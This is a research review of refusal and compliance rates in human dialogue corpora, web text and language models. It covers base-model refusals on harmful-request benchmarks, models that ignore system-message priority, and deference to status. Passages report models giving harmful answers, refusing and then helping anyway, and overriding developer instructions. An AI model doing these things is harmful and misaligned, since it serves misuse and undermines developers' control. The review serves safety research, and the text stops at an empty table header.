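Linguists have labelled whole collections of conversation by what each utterance does, so the directives in them can be counted. The best known is Switchboard, a set of telephone calls of about five minutes each. *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca, 1997) describes how eight graduate students labelled 1,155 of the calls from written transcripts. The published counts cover 1,115 calls with 197,489 utterances.

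The students marked 719 utterances as action-directives, a label that covers commands, proposals and requests such as "Can you pass the salt?". That is 0.4% of the total, or one every 7.8 minutes. Rossi and colleagues found almost the same interval, 7.7 minutes, when people were only talking, compared with 1.7 minutes when they were cooking or doing another task together. The match is partly luck, because the two projects counted different things. Callers can't do physical tasks for each other, and most of the imperatives in Switchboard were commands to speak, such as "Go ahead" or "Tell me more about that".

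The counts also include 10,820 utterances labelled "accept" and 338 labelled "reject". Both labels also cover replies to opinions and statements. When one caller says a film was really good and the other replies "It sure was", the reply is labelled "accept". The 3% labelled "reject" therefore mostly measures how rarely people contradict each other on the phone, rather than how often they refuse to do something.

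Counting the word "no" would be an even worse way to measure refusal. Switchboard has 1,340 plain "no" answers to questions, but a person who says "no" when asked "Do you have any pets?" has complied by answering. People also say "no" to agree with a negative statement.

The main count leaves out directives in the small category of remarks to someone who isn't on the call, such as "My goodness, Diane, get down from there". The category has 115 remarks, though not all are orders, and the label doesn't record whether the listener obeyed any that were.

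The Map Task corpus has far more directives. In each of its 128 dialogues, one person has a map with a route and tells a partner how to draw it on a slightly different map. Carletta, Isard and colleagues, in *HCRC Dialogue Structure Coding Manual*, use the label "instruct" for an utterance that tells the partner to carry out an action. *Maptask Corpus*, a set of tools for processing the dialogues, lists 4,267 of these among 26,743 utterances, or 16%. The corpus has about fifteen hours of speech, so there is an instruction about every 13 seconds.

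The corpus has no label for refusing an instruction. Carletta and colleagues explain that explicit refusals, such as "What do you mean, that won't work!", were too rare to justify a category. They add that people often refuse by ignoring the instruction and starting on something else. Researchers studying Italian map dialogues between people who knew each other very well did need a category for refusals, which they called "object". The number of labelled refusals therefore depends on who is talking and on what the label designers expected to find.

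Compliance is also hard to count. The corpus has 5,605 acknowledgements, but many follow explanations or answers rather than instructions, and the label requires only that the speaker has heard the other person. Someone can say "right" and then draw the line on the wrong side of the stone circle. That error is on the paper map, not in the dialogue, so a model trained on the dialogue would learn only that people say "right". Carletta and colleagues devised a further scheme for recording what the partner drew and when, but at the time only a small part of the corpus had been labelled with it.

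People who can see each other also need spoken acknowledgements much less, because they can nod. The experimenters put a thin screen between some of the pairs. Those pairs would probably acknowledge more in words, even if they were no more willing to comply than the others.

### Requests in email and on Reddit

Written requests are closer to what a web corpus contains, but people often carry them out outside the written exchange. An employee who gets an email asking for a report may attach it to a reply, bring it to a meeting or put it in a shared folder. Only the attachment would appear in the email thread, so a missing reply could mean that the employee delivered the report another way or ignored the message.

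Collections of labelled email have mostly been used to find requests. Lampert, Dale and Paris wrote *Detecting Emails Containing Requests for Action* (2010) to help people who struggle to keep up with the tasks in their inboxes. That only requires labelling which messages contain a request, and such a label does not show whether the recipient acted on it.

In *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think*, Lampert, Dale and Paris found a range of borderline cases that make it difficult for people, let alone programs, to label requests and promises. For example, "Let me know if you have any questions" is phrased as a directive, but someone with no questions doesn't disobey it by staying silent. A compliance rate for email would depend heavily on whether such sentences count as requests.

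Outcomes are known for one collection of requests from Random Acts of Pizza, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to buy them a pizza. SNAP's *Web data*, a dataset page from a Stanford research group, lists 5,671 requests from December 2010 to September 2013 and reports that 24.6% succeeded. Everyone asks for the same thing, so the difficulty of the request hardly varies. *How to Ask for a Favor* (Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2014) used requests like these to study why some succeed, looking at who asked, how and when.

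The other 75.4% are requests that no reader fulfilled. Each request went to everyone who happened to read the forum, and no particular person had to respond. If 500 people read a request and one sends a pizza, the request succeeds, although 499 readers did not do what it asked. The noncompliance rate per reader would be close to 100%, but hardly any of those readers would have written a refusal, so a model's training text would contain almost no record of it.

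The dataset also uses a separate field, outside the text of the request, to record whether a pizza arrived. A model given only the request could not determine the outcome.

In collections at the other extreme, everybody refuses because the researchers asked them to. *A comparative study of Korean and Chinese learners' strategy use* (Xu and Wu, 2026) collected written requests and refusals for 24 set scenarios from 43 native speakers of Korean and 151 Chinese learners. These responses are good evidence of how people word a refusal, but they can't show how often people choose to refuse. The paper also cites earlier work in which only about 7% of Korean participants refused directly. A search for phrases like "I won't" would miss most refusals like theirs, so a low count would be weak evidence that a corpus contains few refusals.

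### Why people write about disobedience

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. In 2013, the researchers Gordon and Van Durme named this problem with learning about the world from text "reporting bias". People tend to leave out what everyone takes for granted, so they write about murder more often than blinking.

Compliance is mostly of the blinking kind. Nobody writes a blog post about a colleague who sent a file when asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees do 98% of what their colleagues ask. Someone later writes about one in ten of the failures and one in a thousand of the successes. Recording then multiplies the odds of failure by 100:

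(2/98) × (0.1/0.001) ≈ 2.04

About 67% of the requests that anyone wrote about would be failures, compared with 2% of the requests that people made.

Fiction probably exaggerates disobedience for a similar reason, since a crew that obeys every order gives a novelist little to work with.

It is less clear what a model learns from this. Most such text reports a failure to comply without reproducing the exchange. "The waiter refused to bring the bill" is part of a restaurant review, and it teaches a model what restaurant reviews are like. Under the earlier mixture formula, a model given a direct request would put most of its weight on documents in which people reply to requests, rather than on reviews. A novel's dialogue is closer to such replies because the refusal appears next to the order, as it would in a conversation.

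Other kinds of page over-record compliance because an editor chose what to publish. A company writing an FAQ page leaves out the questions it doesn't want to answer, so nearly every question on the page has an answer. A baking site publishes the cakes that worked and leaves out the ones that failed. Correcting a whole corpus for both this bias and the opposite one would take a separate factor for each type of document, along with the amount of each type.

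### What a web corpus contains

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of the web falls into each of 24 formats. A large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, labelled tens of thousands of pages, and the researchers trained a much smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. On pages the large model labelled with high confidence, the small one agreed about 92% of the time.

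Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus, product pages 11.5% and news articles 9.0%. Any of these can contain directives, but people seldom reply to them on the page. The table shows the formats most relevant to requests and answers. Its last two columns show what remains after each of two popular quality filters, which keep only the highest-scoring pages.

| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
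| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Content listings, such as search results | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Tutorials, including recipes | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Stories, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

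A tutorial consists largely of directives, such as "Whisk the egg yolks", but readers follow or ignore them off the page, so the text records almost no compliance or refusal. Any responses usually appear in the comments, where a reader may report having left out the eggs.

The outcome of a directive is most likely to be visible in forums, comment sections, transcripts, fiction and lists of questions with answers. Together these make up 13.9% of the corpus, which is a rough upper limit because most comments are opinions about an article and contain no directive. Pages written to answer questions, the last two rows of the table, make up only 1.2%, but that is still a lot of text. The question-and-answer forums alone contain about 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 million words in all the labelled Switchboard calls.

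The choice of filter changes these amounts. The formats with visible outcomes fall to 9.1% of the text that FineWeb-Edu keeps, because that filter selects for educational value, and rise to 26.4% with DCLM-fasttext. Two developers who start from the same web pages could therefore train their models on very different amounts of human refusal without making any decision about refusals.

The row for content listings is relevant to the view that base models fail because text rarely answers an instruction. One request is most likely to follow another in search results and similar pages, as with the tiramisu and the cake. In the whole corpus, listings have more than six times as many tokens as question-and-answer forums and frequently asked questions combined. After filtering with DCLM-fasttext, they have less than half as many. If the view is right, a base model trained on the filtered text should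 be noticeably more likely to answer. Wettig and colleagues did not test this, because their benchmarks used multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge and common sense.

Developers can also choose the mix of text formats deliberately. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix that would score best on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, and arrived at one with 20.2% tutorials, more than five times their natural share. Training text with that mix would contain many more instructions whose outcome never appears.

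These figures are based on one label per page, so a news story with a long argument underneath it may count as either a news article or a comment section. The researchers combined comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling models did not reliably distinguish them. This hides a useful difference, since forum threads often begin with a request for help and comment sections seldom do. No one counted the directives inside the pages either, so estimating a rate of recorded refusals from document types still requires guesswork.

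### Refusals that no person wrote

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, web text has also contained refusals by AI systems. People post refusals they find funny or annoying, and sometimes paste one into an article or product page without reading it. Developers also add model-written text to training data on purpose, such as the synthetic data Anthropic uses.

This makes it harder to trace a base model's refusals to people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the replies to a type of request in a corpus are refusals, and that people wrote 60% of those refusals and AI systems wrote the rest. A model that learned the frequencies exactly would refuse 10% of the time under plain sampling. Changing the human refusals to compliance, as D′ does, would lower this rate to 4%, so the inherited share would be 60%. Someone who assumed that people wrote all the text would put that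 share at 100%.

AI-written refusals could have more influence than their share of a corpus suggests. They tend to appear in text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, like a chatbot prompt, so the mixture formula gives such documents a large weight for those prompts. Even a small amount of this text may matter. Tice and colleagues changed how often a base model chose misaligned actions by adding synthetic documents that made up about 1% of its corpus.

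Reporting bias affects records of AI systems too, probably strongly. When an assistant writes a good product description, the user publishes it without the request. When the assistant refuses, the user may post the whole exchange to complain. Among requests that appear on the web with an AI system's response, the share refused would then be higher than in actual use.

The AI-written pages are hard to filter out. Some refusals contain a phrase that is easy to search for, such as "as an AI language model", but many others contain only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which a person could have written. Glass and Miron found with OpenOrca that some published tools for detecting refusals miss nearly all refusals.

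AI systems can also influence which human-written text enters a corpus. The DCLM-fasttext filter learned to identify good text from a reference collection that consisted mostly of conversations with GPT-4. It keeps human-written pages that resemble an assistant's conversations, which may be why it triples the share of question-and-answer forums. A model trained on those pages would learn from an unrepresentative sample of human writing, and it is unclear whether that sample contains more or fewer refusals than the web as a whole.

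Using only pages collected before December 2022 would avoid most of these problems, apart from the choice of filter. The corpus would also be older and cover different subjects, so comparing it with a newer one would not isolate the effect of AI-written text. A base model trained only on these older pages is still better evidence about human influence, because any refusals it writes can't have come from ChatGPT.

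## Whether base models refuse as often as their training text would suggest

If a base model copies what people write, it should refuse about as often as people do in the text it learned from. Refusal is the easiest kind of violation to test this on, because a simple program can recognise a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Other violations are harder to interpret, since a base model that ignores a request may only be continuing the text, and one that carries it out badly may lack the skill. Most of the tests use harmful requests, such as asking for a phishing email, because developers want assistants to refuse those.

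### Refusal before fine-tuning

In September 2024, four researchers published an experiment on three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion and Meta's LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used greedy decoding. They counted an output as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

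These base models refused about half as often as their fine-tuned versions and were just as selective about harmless requests. Many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning.

The prompts helped the models somewhat, because all three implied that an assistant was about to reply. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its own chat format, so the researchers changed the label on the reply from "model" to "assistant". LLaMA got the plain labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT", and Qwen got its usual chat format, which also has an "assistant" label.

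Later studies found refusals in newer base models too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted opening phrases in Llama-3.1-8B's replies. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on two sets of harmful requests.

| Base model | Harmful requests | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three models of 2024, on average | 100 from JailbreakBench | 48% | 3% |
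| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from AdvBench | 21% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 from BeaverTails | 48% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 159 from HarmBench | 55% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50 from BeaverTails | 35% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 159 from HarmBench | 61% | 5.2% |

Base models' refusal rates for harmful requests depend heavily on the test. Qwen-2.5-7B refused less often than Llama-3-8B on BeaverTails and more often on HarmBench. Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to Llama-3-8B, but its rate is less than half as high, perhaps because the requests or prompt format differed. A base model therefore has no single refusal rate to compare with a figure for its corpus.

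The low refusal rates for harmless requests are more consistent. Yu and colleagues took their harmless requests from XSTest, where they are written to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama-3-8B refused only two of the 250, so alarming words alone rarely made it refuse.

### What an opening phrase can miss

Counting opening phrases is quick, but it can misclassify replies in both directions. Du and colleagues' list includes "I don't", so it would count a reply that begins "I don't see why not" as a refusal. A base model can also refuse without using a listed phrase, as people often do when they give only a reason.

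A reply can open with a refusal and then comply. On HarmBench, Yu and colleagues checked the first 150 characters of each output for a refusal and used a second program, Llama Guard, to classify whether the output was harmful. For Llama-3-8B, 88 of the 159 outputs counted as refusals and 77 as harmful. These add up to 165, so at least six outputs counted as both, either because the model refused and then helped anyway or because one of the programs misclassified the output. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the two counts add up to 149, so at least ten outputs were neither refusals nor harmful. They may have been nonsense, changes of subject or harmless answers.

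A low rate of harmful answers doesn't prove a high rate of refusal, because an output can be neither harmful nor a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two older base models and had GPT-4 judge the outputs. Llama-2-7B answered harmfully 68.6% of the time and Gemma-7B 85.4%. Assuming no output was both harmful and a refusal, Llama-2-7B refused at most 31% of the instructions and Gemma-7B at most 15%, and the true rates were probably lower.

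Usually, though, a base model that begins to refuse goes on refusing. When Qi and colleagues started the replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and 1.0% for Gemma-7B. They think models learn this in pretraining, since text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to include the requested help. Whether a base model refuses therefore depends largely on its first few words.

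Greedy decoding also makes the comparison with text harder, because a refusal can have the most probable opening even when most of the probability is on compliance, as in the earlier example of replies that begin with "Sorry". A refusal rate of 48% therefore doesn't mean that the model gave refusals a probability of 48%. A model that had learned its corpus exactly could refuse much more often than the people in it.

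### Two models trained on text older than ChatGPT

Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out well after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's, so the models may have learned these refusals from ChatGPT conversations posted online.

LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three models because its web text dates from before November 2022 and its other sources, such as books and code, are unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests.

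LLaMA 1's refusals were also often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. The base model often responded that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to do it, which the researchers called an incompetent refusal. Some of this may reflect how weak the model was, since it sometimes only repeated the instruction. But a person who doesn't want to help may also say "I wouldn't know how", and readers can't tell from the words alone whether that is true.

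After a reader questioned whether the three were really pure base models, one of the researchers tested Pythia 12B. Pythia's training text, a public corpus called the Pile, dates from 2020, so the model can't have learned from ChatGPT either. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. The researcher then added Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". With this introduction, Pythia refused every harmful request, in many cases by saying it was unable to comply.

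The introduction promises helpful answers and doesn't mention refusing, yet it raised the refusal rate from 13% to 100% with no change to the corpus. But the probabilities may have changed much less than the rate did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under the plain prompt the likeliest refusal opening to some request has a probability of 9%, and the likeliest other opening has 10%. If the introduction raises the refusal opening to 12%, greedy decoding switches from never refusing that request to always refusing it. A similarly small change across most of the requests could produce the whole jump.

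The researcher gave no rate for harmless requests with this introduction. If Pythia also responded that it couldn't name three colours, the 100% rate would show a general tendency to decline rather than a reaction to harm.

### Stock phrases, chatbot text, filters and roles

The researchers and their readers discussed four explanations for these refusals. Each one fits some of the models.

One of the researchers came to suspect that base models refuse so much because people often write sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" online. People on forums sometimes say they don't know an answer, and websites display similar sentences when a search or a payment fails. This would explain why LLaMA 1 and Pythia so often said they were unable to help.

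It is less clear why stock phrases would follow harmful requests so much more often than harmless ones. The harmful requests may have been harder to answer. Few people can explain how to build a bomb, so "I don't know how" is a more natural reply to that request than to a request to name three colours. Asking LLaMA 1 hard but harmless questions, such as how to repair a particular model of tractor, would test this. If it refused those as often as the harmful requests, its refusals would have little to do with harm.

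**Chatbot text in the corpus.** LLaMA 1 and Pythia are strong evidence that a base model can learn to refuse without any text from ChatGPT. Such text may still have made newer models refuse more often or in a different style. LLaMA 1's refusal rate was close to the average for all three models, so chatbot text may not have added many refusals in that experiment. The newer models' chatbot-like wording is harder to explain without such text.

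Developers also filter pretraining data and add synthetic data to it. Google filtered Gemma 2's corpus to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Alibaba says it used its own models to write pretraining data for Qwen2 and added instruction data, as it had for earlier Qwen models. Qwen 1.5 may therefore have been trained on many examples of an assistant's replies before any fine-tuning.

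A filter can raise the refusal rate by removing replies that help with harmful requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a corpus contains 100 replies to harmful requests, of which 20 are refusals and 80 give the help. If a filter removes 60 of the helpful replies, refusals rise from 20% of the replies to 50%. People wrote all 20 refusals, so these would still count toward the inherited share, even though the filter made them a larger part of what the model learns.

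However, filtering alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a base model refuse. Google used the same filtering techniques for the first Gemma, but Gemma-7B still gave harmful answers to 85.4% of the instructions in the test by Qi and colleagues. Instruction data doesn't guarantee refusals either. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found little refusal on 60 harmful prompts in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, even though the OLMo 2 midtraining mix includes billions of tokens of instruction data. LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that neither chatbot-written data nor instruction data from a later chatbot is necessary for refusals.

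Experiments show that deliberately changing the training text can make a base model less willing to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), changes to pretraining cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded against a base model from 44% to 11%. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), training on text with added safety reflections cut a similar measure from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a second version. These results don't measure refusals directly, because a harmful request also fails when the model writes something useless.

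Pythia provides the best evidence that a base model's refusals depend on who it predicts is speaking. The mixture formula would predict this, because the prompt's introduction makes some kinds of document more probable. One reader of the 2024 experiment suggested that a model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Nobody in the discussion tested this, but a later experiment tested something similar.

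*Are base models aligned by default?*, a one-person weekend project, tested Qwen3 base models on 28 situations in which a user asks an AI system for something wrong, such as a phishing email. Each prompt ended with "I would choose to", and the test compared the next-word probabilities of verbs such as "refuse" and "decline" with those of verbs such as "help" and "write". In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the refusing verbs had 76% of the two groups' combined probability. Their share was 81 percentage points higher when the prompt began "As a moral person" than when it began "As an immoral person".

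Without any description of the speaker, the refusing share rose steadily with the size of the model.

| Qwen3 base model | Share for refusing verbs, no character given |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 4% |
| 1.7B | 37% |
| 4B | 55% |
| 8B | 67% |
| 14B | 76% |

This resembles what the copying view predicts, since a larger model could have learned more accurately which requests people turn down. But the two groups of verbs together had only about a fifth of the probability among the model's 20 most likely next words. For the phishing email, the 14B model gave "refuse" 11% and "decline" 6%, but also gave "do" 10%, which could lead to either outcome. Asking what a speaker "would choose to" do also invites a moral judgement, which a plain request doesn't. And since Qwen models have a history of training on synthetic and instruction data, the pattern may not come from people.

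Model size can't be the main reason refusal rates differ across model families. Pythia 12B is larger than LLaMA 1 7B but refused much less often under a similar plain prompt.

| Explanation | Models it fits | Models or results against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock human phrases | LLaMA 1 and Pythia, which often claimed inability | The much lower rate for harmless requests, unless harmful ones are simply harder |
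| Chatbot text | Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, which often sounded like chatbots | LLaMA 1 and Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT |
| Filtered or synthetic data | Gemma 2 and probably Qwen 1.5 | Gemma-7B, with the same filtering but few refusals; LLaMA 1 and Pythia for synthetic data |
| Role in the prompt | Pythia, at 13% or 100% depending on the introduction | None directly, but it needs a source for the idea that assistants refuse |

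The role explanation depends on one of the others. An introduction can lead a model to imitate a polite assistant declining a request only if the model could learn this from documents in its corpus. People would have written nearly all such documents in the Pile. They might include exchanges with customer service staff, advice columns and science fiction about computers that disobey. Pythia's refusals are therefore likely to come from human writing, though not necessarily from people who were themselves refusing someone, since a novelist can write a computer's refusal without disobeying any instruction.

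### Counting refusals in the corpus

None of these experiments measures how often people refuse similar requests in the training text. There may be a study that counts refusals in an open corpus and compares them with the behaviour of a model trained on it, but none is easy to find.

For harmless requests, the household videos described earlier offer a very rough substitute. By the earlier estimate, a model that learned perfectly from transcripts of them would refuse about 9% of the time. The base models in the table refused less often, between 0.8% and 5.2% of the time. Greedy decoding may explain the difference, because it tends to remove replies that are a small minority. The requests are also very different, since the people in the videos asked relatives for things like a knife, while the models were asked for things like a poem.

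There isn't even a rough figure for how often people refuse harmful requests in the training text. Someone who asks a forum how to make a bomb probably gets a mix of refusals, jokes, silence and the occasional real answer.

Pythia and the OLMo models would be good to study because their developers have published the training text. Search tools such as infini-gram can count how often an exact phrase occurs in a corpus of this size. That would show whether "Sorry, I can't help with that" is as common as the researchers suspected, but not how often people refuse. Most of the matches could be website error messages rather than replies to requests. Even if they were all replies, the refusal rate would depend on how many similar requests got a different reply, which a phrase count doesn't measure.

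For a proper comparison, researchers could search the corpus for passages that resemble each test request and include a reply, then label each reply as helping, refusing or doing neither. Few passages would match a test request exactly, so the researchers would have to choose a similarity threshold and check whether other thresholds change the result. They would also need to separate replies written by people from those written by AI systems, which is much easier in the Pile than in a newer corpus.

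To measure how often the model refuses, researchers would sample many replies to each request at a temperature of 1, so that the share of refusals estimates the model's learned probability of refusing. They would run each request with several introductions, because the Pythia result shows how much the introduction affects the refusal rate. If the model refused most often on the kinds of request that people in the corpus refuse most often, copying would be a good explanation. If it refused bomb-making requests half the time and people in the corpus hardly ever did, it must have learned to refuse them from something else in the text.

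## Whether models disobey in the same situations as people

Researchers can compare the situations in which people and models disobey, even without counting the refusals in a training corpus. If models copy people, they should disobey most in the situations where people do, and whatever makes people less obedient should have the same effect on models.

### Why patterns are better evidence than rates

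The table gives invented failure rates for people and two models on three kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | People | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a note buried in a long introduction | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| Add the same comment to 15 functions | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| Count the words in a short sentence | 5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Average | 35% | 7% | 35% |

Model B has the same average as people, but it fails at a task that almost everyone can do and succeeds where most people slip. Model A fails far less often than people do, yet it finds the same things difficult. Its odds of failing are a tenth of the human odds in every row:

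log odds (model A) = log odds (people) − log 10

If fine-tuning made a model that copied people more compliant with everything, this pattern could survive even though the rates fell.

A pattern is also harder to match by chance. Five situations can be ordered in 120 ways, so a random order has less than a 1% chance of matching the human one.

But a shared pattern can have causes other than copying. Some tasks are hard for everyone, and some orders deserve refusal from anyone. The training text may also describe the human pattern, and the model may be reproducing that description. The most convincing evidence of copying would be a match on a human habit that has no good reason behind it and that the training text doesn't describe. Testing changes that don't affect people's compliance also helps, since they shouldn't much affect a model that copies people.

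### When two instructions conflict

When people get contradictory instructions, they often choose which to follow based on who gave them. Most AI assistants are supposed to do the same. The developer writes a system message, which the model receives before the user's message. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules for its models, the developer's instructions take precedence over the user's.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six pairs of constraints that no output could satisfy together. One pair required at least ten sentences and fewer than five. The others concerned English or French, capital or lowercase letters, the number of words, whether to include certain keywords, and how often to use the word "like". The researchers combined each pair with 100 ordinary writing tasks and gave each constraint priority in turn, which produced 1,200 prompts. They also wrote a longer,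 more realistic version of each.

They put the prioritised constraint in the system message and the other in the user's message. In one variation they repeated the task in both messages, and in another they added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. The last column below averages over all the variations.

| Model | One constraint, short prompts | One constraint, long prompts | Prioritised constraint, when two conflict |
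| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 82.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 74.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 84.2% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 79.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 85.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 85.1% | 45.8% |

The models followed a single constraint 74.8% to 90.8% of the time, so lack of skill explains only a small part of the drop. The best result for any one variation was only 63.8%, by GPT-4o with the added sentence and short prompts. The models seldom mentioned the contradiction. Llama-70B did so most often, in 20.3% of its responses, and even in those responses it followed the user's constraint more often than the system's. In the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*, changes to the prompts and further fine-tuning brought modest improvements. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

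Whichever constraint had priority, all six models tended to write in lowercase, to write more sentences rather than fewer, and to leave the keywords out. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models prefer lowercase because it predominates in the training text. If so, this preference, like the pull toward "fonder" in the proverb, comes from human writing but not from human noncompliance.

### The CEO and the intern

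Geng and colleagues then moved both constraints into the user's message and attributed them to different sources. In one version, a CEO required one constraint and an intern required the other. In another, one came from a paper in the journal *Nature* and the other from a personal blog. In a third, a majority, such as 90% of surveyed experts, supported one constraint, and only a minority supported the other. The researchers tested three of the six models this way.

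The table shows how often the higher-ranking source won, among outputs that satisfied exactly one of the two constraints.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social framing did better than the system message. Geng and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that models learn about authority, expertise and consensus from human text during pretraining. They suggest that these social priors influence a model more than the system and user roles, which it learns about mainly in fine-tuning.

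The figures support this less well than they seem to. Each constraint came from the higher-ranking source in half of the prompts, so a model that ignored the sources would score 50%. Qwen-7B, at 54%, barely favoured the CEO. Claude, at 32.4% and 36.8%, usually sided with the intern and the blog. The majority was the only source that all three models clearly favoured.

The same baseline applies to the system and user roles. Qwen-7B is at 14.4% with these roles, 36 points below the baseline, whereas the majority framing put it 16 points above. Placing constraints in the system or user message therefore affected Qwen-7B more than any social framing did, but in the wrong direction, because the model followed whichever constraint was in the user's message. The same is true of Claude. Social framings had the larger effect only in GPT-4o-mini.

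Geng and colleagues tested only tuned models and did not examine any training text. Fine-tuning examples could also teach a model to put a CEO's wishes above an intern's. Favoring the CEO may also be a sensible guess about what the user wants, since someone who passes on both demands probably cares more about the CEO's. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how often a person given the same prompt would side with the CEO.

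Even if this pattern comes from pretraining, it would add little to the inherited share. When two orders conflict, people have to disobey one of them, and no edit to the text could make them obey both, so D′ would presumably keep every story about an employee who obeys the CEO instead of the intern.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for similar conflicts inside one tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zeng split the model's score for the first token of its reply into each constraint's contribution. The majority's constraint contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71% of prompts, while the system's contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5%. These percentages measure influence on a single token, not how often the model obeyed. Zeng also found that the model represents the two types of conflict quite differently. That would make sense if it had learned about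 them at different stages of training, but the analysis can't show when it learned either without a base model for comparison.

### Credentials and rank

People also defer to status when it has no obvious connection to the task. In a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, pairs of Air Force personnel judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. They gave more weight to a partner's judgment when they believed the partner had a higher rank. If models had this habit too, it would be good evidence that they copied it from human text.

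*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted the experiment. Two copies of the small model GPT-4.1-nano each rated how positive a film review was. Each copy was then told about the other, shown both ratings and allowed to revise its own. A copy counted as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's.

In a pilot study, Barkett described the partners' credentials, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience. The lower-status copy deferred only 6 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .23). In the main study, the prompts called one copy the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement should take precedence. The junior then deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, a gap of 35 points. When the copies had equal status, the gap was under 2 points.

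Barkett concludes that the models were following instructions about whose opinion counts, rather than responding to status as people do. Unlike military rank, the credentials were relevant to the task, so if anything they should have been more persuasive. This is some evidence against Geng and colleagues' reading, but it isn't very strong, because a nonsignificant pilot result doesn't rule out a small effect and both experiments used old or small models.

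Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. When the weaker model had the senior role, the two deferred about equally often, in 77% and 74% of trials. Barkett suggests that each model had some sense of their relative ability, which the status labels couldn't override. But GPT-4.1-nano deferred to the weaker model in 76% of trials even when the prompts gave no status, compared with about 43% when its partner was an equal-status copy of itself. A simpler explanation may be that different models disagree more often than copies do, and a model can move toward its partner's rating only when the two ratings differ.

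### Simulating Milgram's volunteers

In 1963, Stanley Milgram published the best-known study of when people disobey. As *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes it, 40 men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale University, supposedly to help with an experiment on learning. Each volunteer sat at a panel with 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts, and was told to give another man a stronger shock after every mistake. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If a volunteer wanted to stop, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, such as "The experiment requires that you continue".

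Of the 40 volunteers, 26 obeyed to the end. Most of the others refused to continue at or after 300 volts, when the actor pounded on the wall and stopped answering.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had a version of GPT-3 write the same experiment as a story. Their program described each stage in the third person and ended the description with a name, such as "Ms. Wagner", and the model wrote what she did next. They used a second prompt to ask the model whether she had given the shock. If she hadn't, the program added the experimenter's next phrase and the story continued.

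| | Milgram's volunteers | Simulated volunteers | New scenario, simulated |
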